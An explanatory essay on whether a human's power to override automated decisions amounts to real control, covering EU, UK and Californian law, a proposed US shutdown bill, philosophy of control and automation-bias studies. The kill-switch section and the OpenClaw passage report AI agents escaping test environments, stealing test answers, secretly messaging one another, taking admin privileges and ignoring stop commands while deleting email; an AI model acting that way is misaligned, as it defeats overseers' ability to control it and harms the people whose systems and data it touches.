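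Chambers, in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, advises employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change the outcome. A manager who checks a sample of rejections the following week would fail the timing condition, even if the manager can reverse them. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

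Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the UK has moved from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Except for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, a company may generally let software decide alone if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British employer therefore has less reason than a French one to insist that a person made the decision.

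The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services than the same section sets for almost everyone else. Under the weaker test, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an "opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence" it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have rejected the software's proposal but never looked at it. This comes very close to treating a right to override as a human decision.

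California's privacy regulator recognizes "human involvement" in a decision only if the reviewer meets three conditions. The test applies to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or health care.

The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. Someone who sees that a job applicant scored 62 but doesn't know whether this is a percentile or a predicted chance of success does not meet this requirement.

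The reviewer must also review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision. A reviewer who understands the score but never opens the application fails this condition.

Finally, the reviewer must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. An employee who needs a manager's signature every time they depart from the score probably doesn't have that authority.

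If any condition is missing, the business has to notify people before using the technology, explain its use on request and usually let them opt out. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. California's second condition is the most demanding part of any of these tests because it depends on what the reviewer did in each case, whereas an employer can establish the training and authority for a job once and have them cover thousands of decisions.

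### The duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act has a different purpose from Article 22. Its Article 14 concerns the design of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. A provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to do this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

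- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 describes the ability to override more fully than any of the tests above. Unusually for a law, it names a psychological bias, but it only requires that overseers can stay aware of that bias. A provider might meet this requirement with a paragraph in the manual, and an overseer who has read it can still approve everything.

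The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider must document its assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. But Article 14 doesn't require either of them to measure how many wrong outputs the overseers catch, or how often they override. A system with a clear screen, a good manual and a working stop button can therefore comply with the design duty even if nobody using it has ever corrected a mistake.

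On its plain wording, Article 14 requires that people *can* oversee the system effectively, which is a requirement about the system and its controls. After a serious accident, a regulator might well read "effectively" as requiring evidence, because oversight that never catches anything isn't effective. The main exception, where the law requires a review in each case, is software that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exemptions for policing and border control.

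These obligations do not yet apply to high-risk systems. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to give companies more time. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on whether a person must take part in such decisions.

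### A power to shut systems down

The stop button in Article 14 is for the people who oversee a single system. A US bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the largest AI companies to keep a shutdown capability that the government could order them to use. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of supposedly secure test environments and hacked into other companies.

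The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after certain serious incidents. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

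Unlike Article 14, the bill requires the department to check that the control worked, through an audit, system data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, once a company confirms that it has carried out an order. But this check comes only after an emergency order. The bill doesn't expressly require companies to rehearse a shutdown beforehand, although the department might require this in its detailed rules. An untested switch could fail the first time it is used, after a serious incident has already happened.

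The definition of a serious incident may also leave out events like the one that prompted the bill. It includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers. One could argue that the attack fell outside the test because the agents had left the controlled environment, but the bill doesn't settle this.

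A shutdown power is also useful only if someone notices the problem. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages since May. OpenAI did not learn that some of them had gained administrative privileges until their changes caused a service outage on 4 July. A shutdown power would not have helped in May or June because nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

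The *AI Kill Switch Act* is not law. The tracking site PolicyRisk listed it as in committee in late August 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current two-year session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### One clerk, 400 rejections

Suppose a large employer uses software to score job applications and propose rejections. A clerk approves 400 of these proposals in an eight-hour day, an average of one every 72 seconds. The clerk has had training on the scores and has written authority to change any result, but changes none.

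The average is misleading. According to the log, the clerk opened 20 of the applications and spent 12 minutes on each, which took four hours. The clerk spent the remaining four hours on the other 380, about 38 seconds each, and looked only at the score and a one-line reason.

| Test | The 20 opened applications | The 380 unopened ones |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as applied in Amsterdam | A person probably decided | Probably solely automated |
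| GDPR, as applied in SCHUFA | The scoring may itself be the decision | The scoring may itself be the decision |
| UK, with the ICO's draft guidance | Meaningful involvement | Doubtful |
| UK, intelligence services | Not entirely automated | Not entirely automated |
| California | Human involvement | No human involvement |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No finding on individual decisions | No finding on individual decisions |

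The results are inferences from the wording of the tests, and the intelligence services' test wouldn't apply to an ordinary employer. The table includes it because it would count the clerk's chance to reject each proposal as enough human involvement. The share of decisions made without human involvement is 0% under that test and 95% under California's.

The answer for the 380 is clearest under California's test, because the clerk ignored other relevant information. It is less certain under the UK test, because the clerk has the right training and authority, and 38 seconds could be enough for an applicant who lacks a legally required licence. None of the tests sets a minimum time per case. In Amsterdam, the outcome would depend heavily on the employer's records, and the log would help the applicants more than the employer.

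The SCHUFA approach could count against the employer even for the 20 applications that the clerk read carefully. If an outside company supplied the scores and every low score led to a rejection, a court might treat the scoring as the decision. The employer would reply that the clerk judged those 20 independently and happened to agree with the scores. That is a fair reply, but the outcomes can't support it because all 400 are the same.

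Small changes to the job would also change the results. If the clerk had to ask a manager before changing a rejection, the 20 careful reviews might fail the legal tests in California and the UK, however long they took. If the screen showed the full application next to the score, it would be much harder to prove that the clerk had ignored the application in the other 380 cases, even if the clerk had looked only at the score.

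Article 14 doesn't determine whether a person decided any of the 400 rejections. The software could comply because the clerk was able to understand, disregard and stop it. It is less clear whether the employer met its own duties, since a quota of 400 cases a day is hard to reconcile with the "necessary support" that deployers must give their overseers.

### Overriding and contesting

A clerk with the right to override a decision can choose not to use it, and a rejected applicant can't make the clerk open a file. When the applicant has a right to contest the decision, the employer has to respond.

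The clerk and the applicants also tend to catch different mistakes. The clerk can in principle check all 400 cases but knows only what is in the files, while an applicant knows just one case but may know that the software counted two years of parental leave as unexplained unemployment. The Uber drivers could have explained the trips that looked fraudulent if someone had called them.

Contesting can't replace review, because few people do it. Suppose 20 of the 400 rejections are wrong and one in ten of those applicants contests the result. Even if both succeed, 18 errors remain. Many applicants won't know that software was involved, or will have found another job before the employer replies.

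In the EU and the UK, the specific right to contest an automated decision applies only if the decision was solely automated. The 20 applicants whose files the clerk read may therefore have fewer rights than the 380 whose files stayed closed. This gives companies a reason to add just enough human involvement that a decision no longer counts as solely automated. Metikoš criticises the Amsterdam rulings for limiting the right to an explanation in the same way, since an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority read the GDPR more broadly and granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated.

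The final AI Act partly fills this gap. Once its high-risk rules apply, people will be able to ask for an explanation of an AI system's role in many significant decisions based on its output, even if a person took part. The explanation can show an applicant what to challenge, but it doesn't give them the power to reverse the decision.

Other rules let one right replace another. A Californian business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Conversely, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets British police withhold the rights to information and to contest a decision, for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as they reconsider the decision themselves with meaningful human involvement. The person affected then depends entirely on an official's willingness to override the software, and may never learn that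 there was a decision to contest.

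## Does an available override amount to control?

Under the UK's test for its intelligence services, a decision is not entirely automated if an officer had an opportunity to reject it. There is a serious argument for this test. Someone who knows they can stop a system at any moment is always choosing to let it run, so everything it does happens with their permission, which they can withdraw for any reason. If they never override it, that may only mean that the system does what they want. So a person who could stop a system at any time, and lets it run, controls it.

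Outside computing, people also treat an unused override as a form of control. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal may not touch it for a whole lesson, but most parents would still say the instructor was in charge of the car.

### Control without intervention

In 1978 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a driver who does nothing as his car coasts downhill, because he is happy with its speed and direction. Frankfurt wrote that the driver still guides the car because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so "more or less effectively". *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) uses the case to argue that control can be passive. Frankfurt and Di Nucci wanted to explain what makes a bodily movement an action, but Frankfurt's two conditions apply just as well to a person watching an AI system.

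The political philosopher Philip Pettit has a similar idea, which he calls virtual control. For example, a rider in charge of a herd lets the cattle wander where they like within a valley, but would turn them back if they made for the road. Even if the rider never has to intervene, it is no accident that the herd stays in the valley.

Hindriks (2021) describes some of Pettit's comparisons in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*. A ball rolls in a straight line past a series of posts. The posts don't push it, and it may never touch them, but they would keep it on course if it drifted. A heating system likewise stays off until the room is well away from the target temperature.

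Pettit used the idea to explain why social customs last. People mostly follow a custom out of habit, and think about their own interests only when following it starts to work against those interests. Habit explains why the custom persists from day to day, and self-interest explains why it is resilient, meaning that it survives a shock. Similarly, good software explains why most of an AI system's decisions are right on a normal day, and the override has to explain why they would still be right when the software fails. A long run of good decisions is therefore evidence about the software and hardly any evidence about the override.

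Hindriks objects that in Pettit's examples the standby cause seems to be active from the start. Pettit imagines a golfer who weighs up the advantages of club membership once the fees rise, but golfers often compare fees before they join. Overseers can also be active before they override anything. A manager who chose the benefits software, restricted it to small claims and set its thresholds was controlling it before it made its first decision, and would have done so even without an override button.

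In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) treats controlling for a result as securing it robustly, across a range of ways things might have gone and not just the way they did go. A working air conditioner controls a room's temperature because the room would have stayed within the set limits even on a hotter day. A broken one does not control the temperature, even if the room is just as comfortable on a mild day.

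By this standard, an unused override amounts to control if the person would have stopped the errors that the system could plausibly have made. A person can therefore control some of a system's results but not others. A benefits clerk might reliably prevent absurdly large payments but do nothing to prevent small wrongful refusals.

Power over a system is easier to have than control in this sense. *Just Freedom*, Shand's (2014) review of Pettit's book of that name, explains Pettit's view of freedom with a horse on a free rein. The horse may go where it likes, but its freedom depends on the rider's goodwill because the rider can take up the reins at any moment. A rider who dozes off is still the horse's master but is not keeping it off the road. Similarly, a claimant has good reason to worry about an official who could reverse any payment at will, but that power is no reason to think the official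 prevents mistakes.

Getting the right outcome isn't enough for control either. Di Nucci discusses a standard case in which someone fires at an enemy, and the shot kills only because it wakes a herd of wild pigs that tramples the enemy. Since nobody can control a herd of wild pigs, it would be odd to say the person shot the enemy dead intentionally. Similarly, a clerk who rejected one in twenty of the software's proposals at random would have an override rate of 5% and stop about 5% of its errors without controlling anything.

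### Would the person notice and understand the error?

The argument that an available override amounts to control holds only if, when an error occurs, the person would notice it, understand it, have time to act, and be free and willing to act, and the override would take effect.

Suppose a museum guard has the keys, a radio and full authority to stop anyone, but sleeps from midnight to six. If no thief comes, the museum's records for that night look the same as if the guard had been awake. The guard had the power to stop a thief but no control over theft, because any thief who came during those hours would have got away.

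Overseers can be in the guard's position even while awake. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering. Telling this person to concentrate would achieve little, because the dullness of the job causes the inattention.

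If opening a door rings a bell loud enough to wake the guard, the guard has some control over thieves who use doors. In Pettit's theory, harm serves as the alarm, since people begin to think about their interests once a custom hurts them enough. That works because the person who feels the loss is the person who would act on it. In a benefits office, a wrongful refusal hurts the claimant but not the clerk, so the office has to build an alarm, which will ring only for the kinds of error its designers thought of.

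People can also notice an AI action without understanding that it is wrong. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless". They quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who reports having no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read the first copy's output. A person in that situation still has the right to reject the work, but decides whether to use it based on another AI system's assessment.

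Calling the override "meaningless" goes too far for some errors. A shopkeeper who can't read code can still see that the shop's website is down and restore yesterday's version. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it, which the shopkeeper has in this case. But if the agent had instead made the payment page store customers' card numbers where anyone could read them, the site would have looked fine, and the shopkeeper would have had no reason to restore the earlier version.

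### Would there be time?

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had the expertise and formal authority to review claims, but apparently very little time. ProPublica reported in March 2023, from internal company documents, that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. Software had picked out the claims by comparing each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna would cover for it. The unit here is one refused claim, and a doctor's sign-off counted as review, even though doctors could sign off on a whole batch at once.

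Cigna disputed the report. The company said the software was simple sorting technology rather than AI, and that the checks took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from getting care.

If nearly all the refusals were correct, the credit belongs to whoever wrote and maintained the list of covered treatments. The doctors would still not have caught a bad entry, because nobody can compare a patient's file with a diagnosis in 1.2 seconds.

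Lack of time mostly limits what a person knows about the situation. Sterz and colleagues add that in extreme cases it can also take away the power to act, if the option to override expires before anyone could use it. But some good overrides need almost no time. Sterz and colleagues think a worker who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a colleague, and hits the stop button by reflex, has made a real decision. The time a person needs depends on how obvious the error is, and a wrongly refused medical claim is rarely as obvious as the danger from the robot.

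### Would the person be free and willing to act?

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends action in immigration enforcement cases. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about the tool, and the Guardian reported in November 2024 that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. The Home Office responded that the tool helps staff organise their work and that a person reviews each recommendation.

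Suppose an official has to explain each rejection, which takes five minutes, and doubts 12 of the day's 60 recommendations. Rejecting all 12 would take an hour that accepting them would save. The official is free to reject every one, and no single explanation is much of a burden. But the official will probably first give up the doubts they are least sure about, and so accept some recommendations that are wrong.

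Requiring written reasons discourages careless or prejudiced overrides and leaves a record that can expose a fault in the tool. But Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can hinder oversight as well as help it. People who expect to justify themselves may pay closer attention, but if they must file a report after each override, they may let a bad output stand because they can't think of a good enough explanation. The weakness of the Home Office's arrangement is that it requires reasons only for overrides. It could also require them for a random sample of acceptances.

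Staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, could lose their jobs for disagreeing with an algorithm. It predicted how many days older patients would need in rehabilitation after a hospital stay. STAT News reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, and that those who missed their targets risked discipline or dismissal. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could still give one patient two extra days, but would have to take those days from other patients. UnitedHealth said that the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

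Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", which make no difference to what happens, from options that are real but unattractive. If an employee who insisted on a longer stay would have got it for the patient, these employees had a real option to override. But their employer did not want anyone to use it, and the distinction matters little to a patient sent home too early.

People can also be unwilling to override a system because their duties conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who has to correct unfairness in a hiring system and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If correcting the unfairness requires inviting people with lower scores, the manager can't do both, and may leave the override unused even if nobody has threatened them.

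### Would the override take effect?

Suppose two alert, conscientious experts each watch over a chemical plant from identical control rooms for ten years. Neither ever presses the red stop button, because nothing goes wrong. In one room, however, a builder cut the button's hidden cable before the first shift. The operators had the same training, thoughts and spotless record, but only one of them could have stopped the plant. The other had a pseudo-option, and could have discovered this only by pressing the button.

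Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, discovered in February 2026 that one of her own controls over an AI agent did not work. She had given her email inbox to OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, and told it to confirm with her before acting, but it started deleting messages. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her public account, in which she wrote "I couldn't stop it from my phone" and described running to her Mac mini as if to defuse a bomb. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she posted screenshots of the stop commands the agent had ignored.

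Accounts differ on how much she lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at a huge chunk of her emails, while AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent "attempted" to delete them.

Yue suspected that compaction was the cause. When a session grows too long for the AI model to process at once, the software compresses the earlier part, and an instruction such as "confirm before acting" can get lost. That would explain why the agent stopped asking, but not obviously why it ignored later commands. Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, and said she hadn't figured out whether she had missed one.

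She could override the agent by messaging it from her phone, which would work only if the agent read the message and obeyed, or by stopping the program on the computer itself, which didn't require the agent's cooperation. An override that relies on the agent's obedience is weakest when people most need it, because the reason for stopping an agent is often that it isn't following instructions. The request to confirm had the same weakness, since it was also an instruction the agent could ignore. If the email account had let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, that limit would have held whatever the agent did.

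Yue first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust. She later called this a rookie mistake. Pettit's definition explains why the trial misled her. The trial showed only that her instructions worked under one set of conditions, and they failed when those conditions changed to a much larger inbox.

### Multiplying the chances

Even if each of the five premises holds most of the time, the override can fail more often than it works. The hypothetical chances below illustrate this. Each applies only to the errors that got through the steps before it.

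| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Errors remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The person notices the error | 80% | 800 |
| The person understands it | 80% | 640 |
| There is time to act | 90% | 576 |
| The person is free and willing to act | 70% | 403 |
| The override takes effect | 95% | 383 |

**0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.38**

The person stops 38% of the errors and the other 62% escape, though none of the five chances looks very low on its own. For a person to stop 90% of errors, five steps with equal success rates would each have to succeed about 98% of the time.

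In this calculation, a stop button that never failed would raise the total only from 38% to 40%, while the total would rise to 55% if everyone who reached the fourth step were free and willing to act. An office with these numbers should probably review its targets and paperwork before buying a more reliable stop button.

Suppose an office finds, in two separate studies, that its staff notice 80% of errors and would be willing to act on 70%. Multiplying these gives 56% as the share of errors that staff would both notice and act on, but that is correct only if noticing and willingness to act are unrelated. The actual share could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The two are quite likely to be related, because a clerk in a hurry will notice fewer errors and also be less inclined to override the software.

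Overrides can also introduce errors, which the 38% leaves out. If the software makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions, people who wrongly overrode 0.4% of the 99,000 correct ones would create 396 new errors, more than the 383 they had stopped. Sterz and colleagues note that people override accurate outputs when they have too little trust in a system or too much confidence in themselves.

By Pettit's standard, a person who stops 38% of errors has some influence over them, but probably not enough to count as control. An air conditioner that kept the room cool on only 38% of hot days would likewise be considered faulty.

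### Two accounts of what more is needed

Sterz and colleagues ask what a person needs in order to reduce risk, which they take to be the main purpose of oversight. They propose four conditions:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see what could go wrong and what would help
- self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through
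- fitting intentions, which means wanting to do what the role requires

Epistemic access covers noticing and understanding an error, along with most of the problem of time, and causal power covers having a working button. Being "free and willing" combines two conditions, self-control and the right intentions, and a person can meet one without the other. Someone who is severely short of sleep may badly want to do the job but lack the self-control to do it. Sterz and colleagues also imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person may fully meet the first three conditions and will have a high override rate, but has the wrong intentions.

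On this account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A company that gives its doctors 1.2 seconds per claim takes away their epistemic access, and with it much of their responsibility for wrongful refusals, so it can't also present them as the people who answer for those refusals. Several people can share responsibility, and the company may well have had the power, knowledge and freedom that the doctors lacked.

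Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague. A factory robot might need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it could be enough that someone can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. This vagueness is reasonable, but it leaves open whether stopping 38% of errors is enough for a given use. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the overseer's job. It grants that designers may be unable to keep out people with bad intentions, but suggests motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

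Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written with weapons and self-driving cars in mind, sets two conditions for control of a whole system, including the people and institutions involved as well as the machine. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, is that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who understands its capabilities and effects, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. That person may be a designer rather than the operator.

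Both accounts draw on "guidance control", a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, but they disagree about some cases. Di Nucci also suggests using the theory to develop Frankfurt's idea about the coasting car.

A car's airbag inflates in a fraction of a second, too fast for a driver to decide whether it should. During the crash, the driver has neither the knowledge nor the power to oversee it, so Sterz and colleagues' conditions aren't met. But the airbag can pass both of the other tests, because it responds to the facts that made people want airbags, and engineers who understood it can answer for how it works. A button to cancel the airbag mid-crash would give the driver an override but no useful control.

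NaviHealth is a harder case for tracking. The arrangement that STAT News described responded very well to the aim of keeping stays short, but badly to a patient's slow recovery. Whether it meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count as relevant, which is a moral question that the condition doesn't settle. This is less of a problem for Sterz and colleagues, who say that an overseer's role is to reduce risk. An employee who sticks to the target to keep a job may be doing what the employer asks, but lacks the intentions that an overseer needs.

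The four conditions are more useful for judging whether a particular clerk is a safeguard, since one can check them one at a time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is better for finding control, or its absence, outside the override itself, such as in Cigna's list of treatments or naviHealth's length-of-stay target.

### When an override makes things worse

Suppose a ministry is considering software that gets 1,000 of every 100,000 decisions wrong, which is more than it would accept. The supplier points out that officials can override any result. The ministry assumes that they will stop 90% of the errors, leaving 100, and buys the software. If the officials stop only 38%, 620 remain. The override has reduced the software's errors, but the ministry would have turned the software down without it.

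Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that the great majority of the evidence shows people failing to provide the protection that oversight policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm. Sterz and colleagues report that Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world. They describe the remedy as requiring evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

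Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California whom Ahmed quotes, calls it accountability laundering when companies excuse themselves by saying "the algorithm did it". An override lets a company make the reverse excuse, that a person approved the action.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but "pilot error"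 is a poor summary of the accident because the automation had done nearly all the flying until it disconnected.

Overseers seem aware of the difference between nominal and real control. In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than those who had one. This fits the view that responsibility requires both knowledge and causal power. But the finding is about how people felt, and an employer or a court might look only at whether they had the right to override.

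Green's objection is stronger against relying on an override than against having one. A ministry could keep the override but judge the software as if nobody would ever use it. It would then buy only software whose errors it could accept without officials' help, and any errors they did stop would be a bonus. This would avoid a false sense of security and prevent the ministry from using the override to justify software that isn't good enough by itself, which is what worries Green.

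### What an override is still worth

The 38% could be an average of two very different rates. Suppose 350 of the 1,000 errors are obvious and people stop 90% of them, while the other 650 are subtle and people stop 10%. They stop 315 obvious errors and 65 subtle ones, or 380 in all. They would then have a good deal of control over obvious errors but little over subtle ones.

An override can be worth keeping even if people seldom use it, because obvious errors may be rare and still be the ones that matter most. If a corrupted file made the benefits software refuse every claim one morning, or pay each claimant a million pounds, a clerk with no special training would see it and stop the batch. Stopping one such batch could justify keeping an override that had gone unused for years, as long as someone was watching and the override worked. But it wouldn't protect a claimant whose income the software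 had overstated by 8%, because a clerk wouldn't readily notice that error.

Another argument for human decisions is that a person should decide whether to imprison someone, or take a child from a family, even if software would be right more often. A person can listen, understand what the decision will mean for someone's life, and owe them an answer. A program can correctly refuse a claim without anyone having considered the claimant.

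People disagree about how much this should weigh against accuracy, and would still disagree even if they all accepted the same error rates. A parent might well prefer software that takes fewer children away wrongly to a judge who listens carefully but makes more mistakes. Others would say that no family should lose a child to a process that cannot understand what it is doing.

But this defence doesn't justify an override that exists only on paper. Dignity requires a decision-maker who pays attention to the case and understands it, even if that person misses some of the software's errors. Accountability also requires that the decision-maker could have changed the result. Otherwise, the official who answers for it is another moral crumple zone. If an official signs a refusal without opening the file, the program has made the decision, and the official has misled the claimant about who made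 it.

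## Automation bias in experiments

An official may sign a refusal without opening the file because of a quota, or because a manager dislikes overrides. Experimenters can remove those pressures, give people a working override and reliable evidence that the software is wrong, and count how often they still follow the software. The results range from a few percent of judgements to almost every pilot in one flight simulator study.

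### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the definition given by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of error that result from the bias.

A clerk makes a commission error by following wrong advice. For example, the benefits software wrongly proposes refusing a claim because it matched the claimant with someone else's tax file, and the clerk refuses it even though the payslips on the screen show the true income. A clerk makes an omission error by missing a problem that the software failed to flag, such as a forged payslip, when they would have spotted it without the software.

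Complacency is a lack of attention. A complacent clerk stops checking the software because it is usually right, and can then make either error. But a clerk who is paying full attention can also show automation bias, by reading the payslips and still concluding that the software must be right.

A clerk who accepts the software's proposal shows automation bias only if the other evidence was good enough to justify rejecting it. Relying on accurate software isn't a bias in itself. Suppose the software gets 95% of claims right and clerks working alone get 85%. A clerk who accepts every proposal will be wrong in 5% of cases, always by following the software, but will make only a third as many mistakes as a clerk working alone.

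The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is better than the alternative.

Counting how often people accept wrong advice isn't enough to show automation bias. If 30% of doctors accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, but 30% of doctors without the system make the same mistake, the system hasn't made that mistake more common. A good experiment therefore has the same people, or matched groups, judge the same cases with no aid, with correct aid and with wrong aid. Many experiments leave out the condition with no aid.

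### In the flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people working with and without a computer aid. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button at points along a route. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

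Each student faced 100 events. The aid was correct on 88, silent on six and wrong on six. The percentages below follow from the averages for this experiment in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 94% | 82% |
| 6 with no prompt | 59% | 97% |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 35% | About 100% |
| All 100 | 89% | 84% |

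Any response to the six events without a prompt counted as correct, since it showed that the student had noticed the event. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students also followed 65% of the wrong prompts, even though the gauges or map contradicted those prompts.

Across all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it. The published abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events it got right and lowered it by about 52 on events it got wrong. If students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have become harmful overall once it failed on about one event in five.

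The students guessed that the aid gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They followed it too often even though they underestimated its accuracy, so telling people that software is fallible may not change what they do.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, even though researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Afterwards, they wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

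The pilots' actions did not match the policy they said they followed, though one could defend those actions because ignoring a real fire is much worse than losing one engine. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), a study of pilots accustomed to highly automated cockpits, also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. An investigator who asked such a pilot whether they had checked the other indicators might get a sincere but false yes.

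### Doctors with wrong advice

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias in 2012, mostly from medicine and aviation. They pooled results on software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if doctors without advice got 20% of cases wrong, those given wrong advice would get about 25% wrong.

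A later experiment found a much larger gap. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting grades, but the researchers had invented it. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

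| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

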